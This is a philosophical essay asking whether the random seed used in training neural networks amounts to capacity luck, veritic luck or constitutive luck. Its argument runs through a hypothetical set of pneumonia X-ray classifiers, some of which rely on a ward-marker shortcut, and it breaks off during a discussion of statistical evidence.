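# Random Training Seeds and Epistemic Luck: Capacity, Veritic or Constitutive

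## Random seeds and the kinds of epistemic luck

Epistemic luck refers to the various ways chance can contribute to a person having a true belief. Only some kinds prevent knowledge. A person who guesses the right answer does not know it, but a witness who happened to turn around at the right moment does know what she saw. Philosophers have spent about sixty years working out which kinds of luck prevent knowledge and which don't.

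Engineers who train a neural network choose a number, the random seed, that fixes the random choices made during training. Two networks that differ only in their seed can get the same score on the standard test but reach their answers in different ways, one sound and the other based on a coincidence in the training data. An engineer who ends up with the sound network has been lucky. The network has also been lucky in some sense, and the kind of luck matters because one kind would let its correct answers count as knowledge and another would not.

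### Classifiers, features and seeds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as e-mails into spam and ordinary mail. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and give the network batches of examples that people have already labeled with the right answers. After each batch, a program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers then test the network on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.

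A feature is a property of the input that a network uses to reach its answer. The training examples include the right answer but not which property should lead to it. If two properties both correlate with the right answer, a network can do well by using either. One may have a real connection to the question, as the appearance of a lung does to pneumonia. The other may be a shortcut, a feature that only happened to correlate with the right answer in the examples the engineers collected.

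Which of the two features a network ends up using can depend on the seed. Computers produce random-looking numbers from a fixed formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value. It determines the initial weights and the order in which the examples arrive. If the initial weights happen to respond a little more strongly to the shortcut, strengthening that response may be the quickest way to reduce the error. Once the error is small, training does little to move the weights toward anything else. With a different seed, the initial weights could have favored the other feature.

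Engineers call this situation underspecification, meaning that training and standard tests do not determine which of several equally accurate networks results. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe it as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those their training and testing enforce. They point out that standard practice treats networks with nearly equal held-out scores as equivalent even when the networks have found different solutions, and in their own experiments with seeds they found differences that mattered in real use. Sibling networks are networks produced by the same procedure from the same data, but with different seeds.

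### One hundred readers of X-rays

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its engineers train one hundred networks on the same X-rays by the same procedure, changing only the seed. Every network scores 95% on the same 1,000 held-out images.

Thirty of the hundred networks respond to the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves on the lungs in an X-ray. They get 50 images wrong, where the patches are faint or another illness looks the same. These are sound networks, because their answers rest on a feature connected to what the hospital wants to know. The other seventy respond to a small marker that the hospital's technicians put in the corner of the image to show which ward the patient came from. Most patients on the chest ward have pneumonia and most patients elsewhere do not, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 950 of the 1,000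 test images. These seventy are shortcut networks, which ignore the lungs and still score 95%, the same as the sound networks.

The engineers cannot tell from the score whether they have a sound network or a shortcut network, since each gets 950 images right and misses 50. The two could miss the same 50 and never disagree, or miss entirely different ones and disagree on 100. An engineer who picks one of the hundred networks by its score has a 30% chance of getting a sound one. The difference would show if a second hospital put the same marker on every X-ray, because the 70 shortcut networks would give every patient the same answer, while the 30 sound ones would perform much as before.

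On an ordinary image from the first hospital, though, one that shows pneumonia and has a chest-ward marker in the corner, a sound network and its sibling that relies on the shortcut both correctly answer "pneumonia". Calling such an answer a "belief" is a working assumption that lets us apply definitions written for people to networks without first deciding whether networks have minds.

### Why a lucky guess is not knowledge

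The standard illustration in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* is a card player named Dylan. The dealer asks him which card is on top of a freshly shuffled deck. Dylan is fond of jacks and comes to believe it is the jack of hearts. He is right, but he had only one chance in 32, and nobody would say he knew. When the dealer turns the card over and Dylan sees it, he does know. He holds the same belief as before, but its truth is no longer a coincidence because the belief now rests on seeing the card.

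The idea that knowledge excludes accident is old. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that jurors who reach a true verdict through hearsay or a clever speech do not thereby know that it is true. In 1968 Peter Unger proposed the definition, quoted in Yamada's *Getting It Right By Accident*, that a person knows something if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that the person is right about it. Yamada doubts that this condition is sufficient for knowledge but does not doubt that it is necessary.

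For much of the twentieth century, most epistemologists held that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, Duncan Pritchard (2013) describes an office worker who sees what looks like a sniper in the building opposite and concludes that there is a sniper in that building. There is one, but the figure in the window is a piece of cardboard left over from a film promotion, and the real sniper is hiding behind it. The worker had a good reason for a true belief but did not know, because the reason had nothing to do with what made the belief true.

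Cases of this kind are more relevant to the X-ray readers than Dylan's guess is. A shortcut network is right 95 times in 100, so anyone who relied on its test score would have a good reason to. If luck undermines its correct answers, that luck is less obvious than the luck of a one-in-32 guess.

### Luck that does no harm

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that some luck must be compatible with knowledge. It describes a person's imaginary twin, who has all the same thoughts and experiences but lives in a world where a demon constantly deceives him. The twin's faculties are unreliable and the person's are presumably reliable, but neither could tell from experience which of the two he was. Anyone with reliable senses is lucky in that respect, so if luck always ruled out knowledge, nobody would know anything.

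Unger was the first to distinguish the harmless kinds of luck, and he found three. Propositional luck is luck in the fact itself. A car crash may be a complete accident, but a bystander who saw it knows that it happened. Existential luck is luck in being alive to know something. The only survivor of a plane crash is extraordinarily lucky to be alive, but she knows that she survived. Facultative luck is luck in having the mental abilities that knowledge requires. In Unger's example, a bullet hits a person in the head but just misses the regions of the brain needed for thought. The victim is overwhelmingly lucky to be able to think, but can know many things, including that somebody fired the shot.

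The nearest counterpart to facultative luck on Pritchard's own list is capacity luck. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2007), in *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck*, summarizes it as luck in having the cognitive capacities that produced the belief, as when a branch that would have blinded someone misses her shortly before she forms a belief by sight. On that summary, capacity luck is the same as Unger's facultative luck. Pritchard's own wording is a little wider. In the passage that Job de Grefte (2017) quotes in *Luck and justification*, the luck lies in being "in a position to know anything at all at that moment", and the example behind it is a man who is only by accident alive when he sees a turtle crawl past. Unger would have counted that man's luck as existential, so capacity luck covers facultative luck and some existential luck. The facultative part is what matters for the networks,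 since the thirty and the seventy all exist and differ in what they are able to do.

De Grefte adds an example in which a man means to slip LSD into his friend's drink at the cinema but drops it on the floor. The friend watches the film with a clear head, catches a reference to Hitchcock at the end, and knows that he caught it. In the bullet, branch and cinema cases, the person already had the ability and by luck kept it, whereas a sound network did not have its ability before the seed took effect.

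### Evidential and veritic luck

Unger's list shows which luck is harmless but not what harmful luck is. In 1992, Mylan Engel took up that question by distinguishing evidential luck from veritic luck (from the Latin for "true"). On his definitions, a person is evidentially lucky in believing something if it is just a matter of luck that she has her evidence but, given that evidence, it is not a matter of luck that her belief is true. She is veritically lucky if, given her evidence, it is just a matter of luck that her belief is true.

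Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She is lucky to have seen his face, because she would have had no idea who he was if she had been looking down at the cash drawer. But she saw him clearly, and given what she saw, it is not luck that she is right. She knows who robbed the bank. The office worker, by contrast, saw only a cardboard figure in a window, and given that evidence, it is pure coincidence that a real sniper is in the building.

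Engel held that only veritic luck excludes knowledge. He had no proof and, as de Grefte reports, thought the prospects of finding one dismal. The argument rests on cases where nearly everyone agrees that a justified true belief falls short of knowledge, and where veritic luck turns out to be present. This is decent support, but it depends on agreement about the cases, and people sometimes disagree.

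One such dispute concerns evidential luck. Gilbert Harman imagined a woman, called Jill in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. His associates, fearing a coup, have announced on television that he survived. Jill usually turns on the television when she gets home, but today she does not. Harman thought that she does not know of the death. Engel thought that she does, because she is lucky only in the evidence she has. Hamid Vahid sided with Harman, on the principle that a person lacks knowledge if she could easily have been unjustified in her belief. The encyclopedia objects that this principle would imply that the teller lacks knowledge too, since she could easily have been looking at the cash drawer. The objection seems to defeat the principle as Vahid stated it, even for someone still uneasy about saying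 that Jill knows.

De Grefte uses an odd example to argue that evidential luck is harmless. A superstitious man takes a broken twig for a sign from the gods, digs beneath it for treasure, and finds an encyclopedia, which he reads. What he learns from it is knowledge, provided that the encyclopedia is a good one. On this view, the quality of the evidence matters to knowledge, but how someone came by it does not.

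Engel's definitions were made for people and do not carry over smoothly to networks, because both hold the evidence fixed and it is not obvious what a network's evidence is. If it is the whole X-ray, a sound network and its counterpart that relies on a shortcut have the same evidence for the same answer. If it is only the part of the X-ray that each network uses, their evidence differs, but only because they process the same X-ray differently.

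### Pritchard's modal version, and safety

Pritchard's definition of veritic luck avoids that awkwardness because it holds fixed how the belief was formed. It is based on a general account of luck, which *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (Pritchard, 2015) states in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and it is close to the actual world if little would have to differ. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but fails to happen in a wide class of close worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. By this definition, a lottery win is lucky but the sunrise is not.

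A possible world's closeness differs from its probability, which Pritchard illustrates with two people holding losing tickets in a billion-to-one lottery. One infers from the odds that she has lost. The other reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows, yet a misprint is more likely than a win. Pritchard argues that the world in which the ticket wins is very close, because only a few colored balls would have to fall differently, whereas a misprint would take a string of mishaps among careful people. Lasonen-Aarnio reasonably doubts that there is a principled way to count the more likely event as the more remote one. If Pritchard is right, we cannot tell from a score of 95% alone whether a given correct answer was lucky, because the score measures only how often answers are correct.

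The account gives a definition of veritic luck when applied to belief. In Pritchard's 2003 version, a true belief is veritically lucky if and only if it is false in nearly all nearby possible worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. The 2015 version requires only a wide class of close worlds in which the same basis leads to a false belief, and the closer those worlds are, the luckier the belief.

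The corresponding condition on knowledge is safety: a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given the way it was formed. In his 2013 chapter, Pritchard defines a safe belief as a true belief such that, in close possible worlds where the person still forms a belief on the same basis, that belief is also true. His book *Epistemic Luck* (2005) had already offered an account of this type as the remedy for veritic luck, while treating what a person can tell by reflection as a separate problem. He takes safety to be necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, because knowledge must also reflect the knower's ability.

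Philosophers disagree about how much error a safe belief can tolerate. Some require truth in all the closest worlds where the person holds the belief, others only in the overwhelming majority of nearby ones. Pritchard's 2005 formula used the phrase "nearly all (if not all)". He moved toward the stricter view because of the lottery case, in which a ticket holder who reasons from the odds would be wrong in only a tiny share of cases and still does not know. By 2015 he had settled on a sliding scale that allows no error in the very closest worlds and more in worlds further out. A way of forming beliefs that went wrong in one close case out of twenty would not be veritically lucky by the 2003 definition, but it would fail the strictest version of safety.

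All these versions rely on the clause about the same way of forming the belief to keep evidential luck harmless. Pritchard describes a woman who happens to pass a colleague's door just as the colleague, who always speaks the truth, says on the phone that so-and-so is wearing odd socks. Had she passed a minute later, she would have heard nothing, and she might then have made a wild guess about the socks and got it wrong. That possible error does not count against her, because guessing is a different way of forming a belief from hearing a reliable colleague. The clause limits the question to how things might have gone for a person who forms beliefs as she in fact did, and excludes cases where she was never in a position to do so.

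The clause also widens the range of errors that count. Someone who settles sums by tossing a coin may come to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, which could not have been false. Pritchard still considers the belief unsafe, because the same method could easily have produced the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. Safety depends on whether the method of forming beliefs leads to falsehoods in nearby cases, whatever those falsehoods are about. An X-ray reader's wrong answer about a different patient may therefore bear on whether its right answer about this one was safe.

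It is hard to say what counts as the "way" a belief is formed. Lasonen-Aarnio illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and someone glances at it and forms a true belief about the time. Everybody agrees that this is luck. If the way of forming the belief is "looking at this clock", the belief is true in most nearby worlds, because the clock is normally reliable and is running in most of them. If the way is "looking at this clock while it is stopped", the belief is false in most nearby worlds. Lasonen-Aarnio suspects that philosophers pick whichever description gives the verdict they have already reached about knowledge. In *Epistemic Luck*, a review that shares its title with Pritchard's book, Adam Leite makes the related complaint that Pritchard never fixes which worlds are "nearby", so it can be hard to tell whether a given belief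 passes.

Both complaints apply to random seeds. Suppose the hospital's engineers pick one of their hundred networks and happen to get one of the thirty that read the lungs. A patient with pneumonia comes in, and the network answers "pneumonia". We could describe its method as reading the lungs, or as running whatever network the seed produced, and seven in ten seeds produced a network that reads the marker. The luck involved may be capacity luck, which was over before the patient arrived, or veritic luck, which attaches to the answer itself. Or neither term may fit, and the better one may be constitutive luck, Thomas Nagel's name for luck in what one is.

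## Capacity luck: the network is lucky to have a reliable ability

The first reason to call the seed capacity luck is that it affects the network only during training. Engineers choose the seed before training starts, and the weights stop changing when training ends. This kind of classifier makes no random choices when it reads an X-ray, so the same image always produces the same answer. By the time a patient with pneumonia arrives, the seed has already helped determine whether the hospital's network responds to cloudy patches on the lungs.

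A defender of this view could set out the argument as follows:

1. The seed affects a network only during training, which ends before the network answers any question about a patient.
2. A sound network comes out of training with a reliable ability to tell from the lungs whether someone has pneumonia.
3. When a sound network gives a correct answer, it normally does so because of this ability. Given how it reached the answer, then, it is no accident that the answer is right.
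4. Luck in having an ability is compatible with knowledge. The luck that rules out knowledge is luck in a belief's being true, given how the believer formed it.
5. Therefore the luck of the seed does not stop a sound network's correct answers from being knowledge.

This conclusion removes one obstacle to knowledge but leaves open whether networks have beliefs at all. It includes the word "normally" because a sound network makes mistakes when another illness looks like pneumonia, and may sometimes be right about such an image by luck. The same is true of a radiologist, and this luck does not come from the seed.

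Unger's definition of knowledge gives the argument some support. Its full wording, which Yamada quotes, requires that the person not be right by accident at the time in question, and an accident last month need not make someone right by accident today. But timing alone does not establish the argument. Russell's clock stopped twelve hours before anyone glanced at it, and the person who read it was still right by luck. A sound network differs from the stopped clock because its answer depends on the state of the patient's lungs, whereas the clock's reading had no connection with the time of day. The argument therefore depends mainly on the network's ability.

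### Bullets that miss

Unger's gunshot victim is the model for the claim that luck in having an ability does not prevent knowledge. The victim can still think because of an accident, and is right that somebody fired a shot because of that thinking.

Pritchard has a similar case with a real sniper instead of a cardboard one. A woman happens to glance down at just the right moment and so narrowly avoids being killed. As she glances down, she also sees that her socks do not match. She is lucky to be alive, and therefore lucky to be in a position to know anything, including this. But Pritchard argues that, because she got a good look at her socks from close by, it is not a matter of luck that her belief is true.

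The sound network is right about a patient only because the engineers happened to choose a good seed, just as the woman is right about her socks only because the sniper missed. Nobody takes her luck as a reason to doubt that she knows what she is wearing.

Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, calls this harmless variety situational luck. In one of Carter's examples, James narrowly escapes a car wreck and is lucky to have a working brain, and so to have any true beliefs. In another, Emma learns an obscure fact about Napoleon from an excellent history professor. Without a glitch in the registrar's computer, she would have had a less knowledgeable teacher who never mentioned it. On Carter's definition, a person's true belief is situationally lucky if and only if there is a wide class of nearby possible worlds in which the person does not truly believe the same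 thing. This definition does not hold fixed how the person formed the belief, so it includes worlds where Emma never thinks about Napoleon. Carter distinguishes situational luck, where it is a matter of luck that the person *has* a true belief, from veritic luck, where it is a matter of luck that the belief *is* true.

Situational luck fits the X-ray networks less well than it fits James. James would have had no beliefs if he had died, but a network with a bad seed still answers every question and is usually right. Of the 950 test images that a sound network gets right, the shortcut networks also get at least 900 right, because the marker misleads them on only 50. If the nearby worlds are those in which the engineers chose other seeds, at most 50 of the sound network's correct answers are situationally lucky. The ability behind the answers, however, is lucky in all 950 cases.

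### Everyone is lucky to have working senses

Cases like these are persuasive, but an opponent could say that seeds are different. The argument from ubiquity is more general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a paradox of three claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true: we know a great deal, luck is incompatible with knowledge, and luck affects everything we believe.

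The claim that luck is everywhere is supported by the case of a believer and her twin, whom a demon deceives. In one main family of theories, whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends only on what is inside the believer, such as her experiences and reasons. The twin has exactly the same reasons, but almost all of his beliefs are false, so it is partly luck that hers are true. The other main family requires something that she may be unable to detect, such as a reliable process for forming beliefs. It is then no longer luck that her beliefs are true, because a reliable process tends to produce true ones. But it is luck that her processes are reliable, since the twin's are not and neither of them can feel any difference. Requiring beliefs to be safe does not remove the luck either, because none of the twin's beliefs are safe and she is lucky that many of hers are.

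Luck is therefore involved whichever theory is right, and it is far more plausible that some luck is harmless than that nobody knows anything. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in a line that appears in *Knowledge and Luck*: "It is always by favour of Nature that one knows something." Anyone who argues that a sound network lacks knowledge because it might have turned out worse has to explain why the same objection does not apply to people.

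The comparison with the demon's victim is loose, however. The person and her twin have the same faculties in different worlds, whereas a sound network and a shortcut network have different abilities in the same hospital, so the network's luck lies in its make-up rather than its surroundings. A world run by a deceiving demon would also be very different from ours, so by Pritchard's standard of close worlds it is hardly luck that we escaped it. Getting a sound network does count as luck by that standard, since seventy of the hundred seeds gave a different result and the engineers had only to type another number as the seed.

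Defenders can repair the argument with a closer example. Suppose two sisters each had an even chance of inheriting a gene that causes blindness, and only one inherited it. The other is lucky in her make-up, because she could very easily have been blind. Nobody would say that this luck stops her from knowing what she sees.

A skeptic might accept all this and conclude instead that people know less than they think. In *Armchair Luck*, a paper about luck in subjects such as mathematics and logic, Miščević discusses a worry of Michael Dummett's. Suppose that space really is Euclidean, so that school geometry is exactly true of it, and that people have an inborn conviction that it is. If they would have had the same conviction whatever the shape of space, its truth is blind luck. Dummett, as Miščević reads him, thought that such luck is incompatible with knowledge. Miščević writes that cases of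 this kind seem to suggest that capacity luck is "often not harmless", but he holds that people need some luck of this sort and can have it without losing their knowledge.

Dummett's worry applies to a conviction that does not respond to the facts. A sound network does respond to them, because its answer would be different if the lungs were clear. But the skeptic can raise the same worry about the network's tendency to use the lungs instead of the marker. That tendency was not a response to the fact that the lungs are what matters, since either feature would have reduced the error in training. It therefore seems to be blind luck that the tendency suits the task. This is the hardest objection for the capacity view to meet, and the answer depends on what an ability contributes to knowledge and whether its origin matters.

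### Success through ability

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities or intellectual character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, many of them hold that to know something is to believe the truth because of one's intellectual virtue. For one group, including Ernest Sosa and John Greco, a virtue can be as ordinary as good eyesight or a good memory.

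Sosa treats believing as a kind of performance and assesses it as he does any other. A performance is accurate if it achieves its aim, adroit if it manifests competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. An archer's shot is apt if it hits the bullseye because she shot competently. Since the aim of belief is truth, an apt belief is one that is true because the believer is competent, and Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. The scheme also covers unintentional performances, such as a heartbeat, so it is easier to apply to a network than an account that requires deliberate thought.

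Sosa defines a competence as a disposition, with a basis in the one who has it, that would make success highly likely in appropriately normal conditions. The definition sets no condition on how the disposition arose. In a sound network the basis is the finished weights, and the network's correct answers about lungs come from them. Sosa also holds that an archer's shot can be apt even if she was lucky not to be drugged before the competition and so could easily have missed. Her case resembles the networks' more closely than the gunshot victim's does, because if drugged she would have kept shooting, but badly, much as a network with a bad seed keeps giving answers.

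An opponent might think that an ability must belong to its owner in some stronger sense, perhaps by being the owner's own work. Jennifer Lackey raised a related problem for the view that people deserve credit for whatever they know. She argued that innate knowledge seems possible, but that the person would deserve no credit for it, because the most salient part of its explanation would be natural selection or something similar. Wayne Riggs replied that "credit" can mean either that a person deserves praise for a true belief or that the belief is attributable to her as an agent, and that knowledge requires only the second. By this standard, a sound network's correct answer can be attributable to the network although the network deserves no praise for its weights. The network may not be enough of an agent for Riggs's purposes, but that does not depend on the seed.

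Lackey's point about explanation causes more trouble. Which explanation stands out depends on what someone wants to know. If a doctor asks why the network answered "pneumonia" for this patient, the natural reply is that it detected the patches. If an engineer asks why it was right about a patient its sibling got wrong, the natural reply is the seed. Greco accepts that explanations shift like this and concludes that claims about knowledge shift with them. A defender of the capacity view who follows Greco must allow that the doctor can truly say the network knows while the engineer can truly deny it. The defender could instead hold that the ability explains the answer in both conversations, and that the seed explains only why the network has the ability. This seems better, since the engineer is asking about the difference between two networks.

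The support from virtue epistemology is also partial. Linda Zagzebski and others think of intellectual virtues as cultivated traits, such as conscientiousness, and a seed cannot supply a cultivated trait. Pritchard (2012) argues in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* that knowledge requires both ability and success that is not due to luck, and that these requirements are independent. A belief can therefore come from real ability and still be true only by luck. If he is right, defenders of the capacity view must show both that a sound network has an ability and that its answers could not easily have been wrong.

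### Sparing an ability and creating one

Unger's victim could think before the bullet arrived, James had a working brain before the wreck, and Sosa's archer could shoot before she escaped the drug. In each case, luck only preserved an ability that already existed. A network with only its starting weights cannot read X-rays, so the seed helps to create that ability rather than preserve it.

This difference changes what luck explains. The gunshot victim thinks well because of years of ordinary development, not because of the bullet, whereas the sound network has a good way of reading X-rays partly because of its seed. The bullet cases show that it is harmless to keep a good ability by a narrow margin, but they leave open whether it is harmless to acquire one by chance. The capacity view's most vivid examples therefore do not directly support it.

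Defenders of this view can reply that the seed is only partly responsible for the ability. Training strengthens the response to cloudy patches because patients with pneumonia tend to have them, and that connection is not accidental. The seed determines only which of two useful features the network comes to rely on.

Carter's example of Emma can be adapted to test this reply. Suppose the glitch puts her in a class where she learns to read old French handwriting, so it helps to create an ability she would otherwise lack. When she later reads a letter of Napoleon's, it would be odd to deny that she knows what it says on the grounds that the registrar's computer had a glitch. To bring the case closer to the X-ray networks, suppose that only three students in ten learn to read the script, while the other seven pass the exam by memorizing the sample letters. Emma is one of the three. It still seems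 that she can read the letter and knows what it says. Her classmates' failure is a reason to test her before relying on her, but it does not make her worse at reading.

The reply looks sound for abilities that someone learns in a recognizable way. Philosophers agree less about abilities that appear without learning, such as one that a brain lesion happens to produce, or those of Swampman, a creature that lightning assembles by chance. A trained network falls somewhere between these cases and Emma.

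According to Šuster's *Lucky Math* (2017), Miščević makes the stricter demand that a true belief remain stable under small changes in the believer as well as in the world. With a different seed, many sound networks would have been shortcut networks, which give different answers when the marker doesn't match the lungs. Defenders could reply that changing the seed is not a small change, because although the seed is a single number, it affects practically all of the starting weights. The resulting sibling network may resemble the original no more closely than one of Emma's classmates resembles her.

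### The seventy shortcut networks

The argument covers only thirty of the hundred networks, because its premise that the network has a reliable ability to read the lungs is false of the other seventy. Classing the seed as capacity luck does not give them that ability. They lack it through bad luck, but they still lack it, just as a person blinded in an accident that was not her fault still cannot see.

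Explaining why the seventy shortcut networks lack an ability is harder than it looks. Carter, following Greco and Sosa, takes cognitive abilities to be competences whose exercise reliably leads to truth. At the first hospital, a shortcut network is right exactly as often as a sound one. If that were enough for an ability, the argument would cover all one hundred networks, and it would no longer matter whether a network relied on lungs or markers. Defenders can appeal to Sosa's "appropriately normal conditions" and deny that one hospital's way of marking its images is normal. They would then have to say which conditions are normal, and why those at the first hospital are not, given that the network works there.

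Pritchard's work suggests a better answer. He imagines someone who tosses a coin to form beliefs about the color of the next person's socks, while a helpful demon makes sure that the socks always match. Her beliefs are safe, because they could not easily be false. She still does not know the color, because her success does not come from her abilities, and the demon is fitting the facts to her beliefs when it should be the other way around. Now suppose the hospital assigned patients to wards so strictly that the marker always agreed with the diagnosis. A shortcut network would be right every time, but the credit would belong to the doctors who sent the patients to the right ward, because the network would be repeating the results of their work without detecting anything in the lungs.

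A shortcut network has a much weaker case for knowledge than a person who learns from others, even if the network's score is perfect. In another of Lackey's examples, a visitor to Chicago asks a passerby for directions to the Sears Tower and, Lackey thinks, comes to know where it is, although the passerby deserves nearly all the credit. But the visitor does contribute something because, as Greco points out, people use social and cognitive abilities when they judge whether a speaker is competent and sincere. Nobody meant the ward marker as a statement about pneumonia, and the network would keep giving the same answers if the marker no longer had anything to do with the illness.

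A sound network could still know that a patient has pneumonia even if the engineers cannot tell it from a shortcut network by its score. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists widely agree that a person can know something without knowing that she has met the condition that rules out harmful luck. But if the engineers believe the diagnosis because a network with a good score gave it, they are relying on an ability that the network has only a 30% chance of having. A long record of success at the first hospital would not help them much, since a shortcut network would build up the same record. The luck in any one finished network is settled before the patient arrives, but a hospital that keeps training new networks faces it again each time. If the engineers retrained the network every month with a new seed, the chance that two networks in a row were sound would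 be 9%.

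## Veritic luck: the network's answer is only luckily true

A shortcut network can be right about a patient's lungs without responding to them. If every X-ray at the second hospital carries the marker that the first hospital uses for its chest ward, a shortcut network will answer "pneumonia" for every patient there. If ten of the next hundred patients have pneumonia, it will be right about those ten and wrong about the other ninety.

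The ten correct answers are true by veritic luck. The standard comparison is Russell's stopped clock. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) imagines someone looking at the clock at exactly 8:14, the time it shows. At 8:15 the clock would still have shown 8:14, and her belief would have been false. Similarly, at the second hospital, the marker would be in the same place on a healthy patient's X-ray, and the network would give the same answer.

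Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, offers a test for cases like these. Sam sees Judy on the street and correctly takes her to be Judy, but she has an identical twin, Trudy, whom he might well have met instead. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he is right only by accident and does not know that she is Judy. If he can tell the twins apart, he may know, even if he cannot say how. At the second hospital, a shortcut network cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one, but a sound network usually can.

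The seed does not affect whether the network's answer is luckily true. One training procedure might yield a marker-reading network from every seed, and another from only one seed in a hundred. A hospital that ends up with a marker-reading network has had very bad luck with its seed in the second case only, but in both cases the network will be right about the same ten patients for the same reason. The seed helps explain why the hospital's network responds to markers. It does not explain why a particular patient with a marker also has pneumonia, which is the coincidence that makes the answer lucky. Similarly, someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock is equally lucky whether it stopped because of a rare fault or because nobody wound it.

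### Sound networks with unsound siblings

It is harder to say whether a sound network is right by luck when most of its siblings are shortcut networks. For example, a woman on the first hospital's orthopedic ward came in with a broken hip and has since developed pneumonia. Her X-ray shows cloudy patches, but the marker in the corner is not the chest ward's. A sound network detects her pneumonia, but a shortcut network misses it. The hospital has a sound network, so it gets the right answer.

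Someone could argue as follows that this answer is veritically lucky. The hospital gets its answers by training a network on its X-rays, checking the score and using the trained network. The seed is a random step in that procedure. With another seed, the same training would probably have led to the wrong answer about this woman, since seventy of the hundred seeds yield a network that relies on the marker. By Pritchard's standard, the world in which that happens is also very close, since the engineers needed only to type a different number and had no reason to prefer the one they typed.

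The argument is most persuasive if the hospital trains a new network for each patient. About three times in ten, it would get a network that reads the lungs and would be right about the woman with the broken hip. Few people would say that the hospital knew her diagnosis on those occasions. A defender of the veritic view can ask why training one network and keeping it should give the hospital knowledge, since that network's seed was just as random.

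One reply comes from a detective story by Paulina Sliwa, which Murata (2024) discusses in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*. A detective is about to close a murder case in which everything points to a jilted lover with a record of assault. As she leaves the scene, a large spider crawls across a tiny clue she has overlooked several times. The clue leads her to the real killer. Sliwa and Murata both think she knows who did it, although without the spider she would have arrested an innocent man.

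Murata explains that she seems to be right by luck only if we start from the moment before she noticed the clue. Pritchard's definition starts from the way she actually formed her belief, and given the clue she could hardly have gone wrong. On this account, luck at an early stage does not make a belief formed later only luckily true. Before training, it was a matter of luck whether the hospital would get the hip patient's diagnosis right. But the network formed its answer from her lungs, and an answer formed that way could not easily have been wrong.

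Murata also quotes Pritchard's contrasting case of a detective who relies on prejudice and happens to be right. That detective does not know who did it, and a shortcut network is more like her than like the detective with the clue.

The spider story does not settle the matter, because the spider drew the detective's attention to evidence that she already knew how to use. The seed affects how a network uses the evidence it gets about a patient, without adding any evidence. A closer analogy would be a spider bite that turns a prejudiced detective into a careful one, and people would probably be less sure what to say about that case. The argument from other seeds depends on whether training is part of how a network forms its answer about a patient, or only part of the network's history.

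### When the answer could easily have been unjustified

The argument from other seeds is weaker for a typical patient on the chest ward. If his X-ray shows clear signs of pneumonia and carries the chest-ward marker, all hundred networks answer "pneumonia". Another seed might have changed the reason for the answer, but the answer would still have been true. Someone who thinks the sound network's answer is lucky even here could point to errors about other patients, or hold that the answer is faulty because it could so easily have had a bad basis.

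Vahid's condition on knowledge supports the second claim. Under this condition, a belief is not knowledge if the person who holds it "could have easily been unjustified in holding that very belief", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Vahid calls the luck involved justification-oriented luck.

This condition seems to fit the seed very well. The sound network gives the right answer about the chest-ward patient on a good basis, but with another seed it would probably have given the same answer on a bad one.

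The usual counterexample to Vahid's condition is a bank teller who sees a robber's mask slip and recognizes the bank president. She clearly knows who the robber is, even though she could easily have been looking at her cash drawer at that moment. A defender of Vahid could answer that she would then not have held the belief, and could limit the condition to cases where someone could easily have held the same belief for a bad reason. The limited condition allows the teller to know, but it still counts against the sound network, because a sibling network that relies on a shortcut gives the same answer for a bad reason.

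A small change to the story defeats this version too. Suppose the teller has a grudge against the president and would have believed he was the robber out of spite even if the mask had not slipped. But it did slip, and she saw his face clearly. She knows who robbed the bank, even though she could easily have held the same belief for a bad reason. If that is right, the fact that networks trained with other seeds would have reached an answer for bad reasons does not undermine a sound network's answer.

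The shortcut siblings' answers may also be justified. According to reliabilism, which Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs. At the first hospital, relying on the marker gives the right answer 95% of the time. On that theory, all hundred networks give justified answers there, and none violates Vahid's condition.

### Luck built into the process

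Vandenburgh accepts that a model's high accuracy can justify its users in believing its answers. He asks whether they can also know that the answers are correct, which he thinks they must if they are to trust the model. His main example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients without Covid come from one public collection and those of patients with Covid from another. The model does extremely well on the test images, partly because it has learned to tell the two collections apart. For instance, images in one collection tend to have more space above the patient's shoulders.

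Vandenburgh compares believing such a model to believing a stopped clock, but sees a difference. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, and a person who looks at a stopped one is unlucky in her surroundings. With a model that relies on the space above the shoulders, the dependence on luck is "built into the belief-forming process itself".

This leads him to a second comparison, with purely statistical evidence. In the Blue Bus case, a well-known puzzle about legal proof, a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company operates 80% of the city's buses. Anyone who blames the company will probably be right, but the evidence doesn't justify punishing it or ending the search for eyewitnesses. Nobody could claim to know that the company was responsible, because its share of the buses has no direct bearing on this crash. Vandenburgh gives two reasons for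 thinking that some models leave their users in the same position. If only 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right, whatever features it uses. And engineers generally train models to be accurate, which a model can achieve by using the wrong features.

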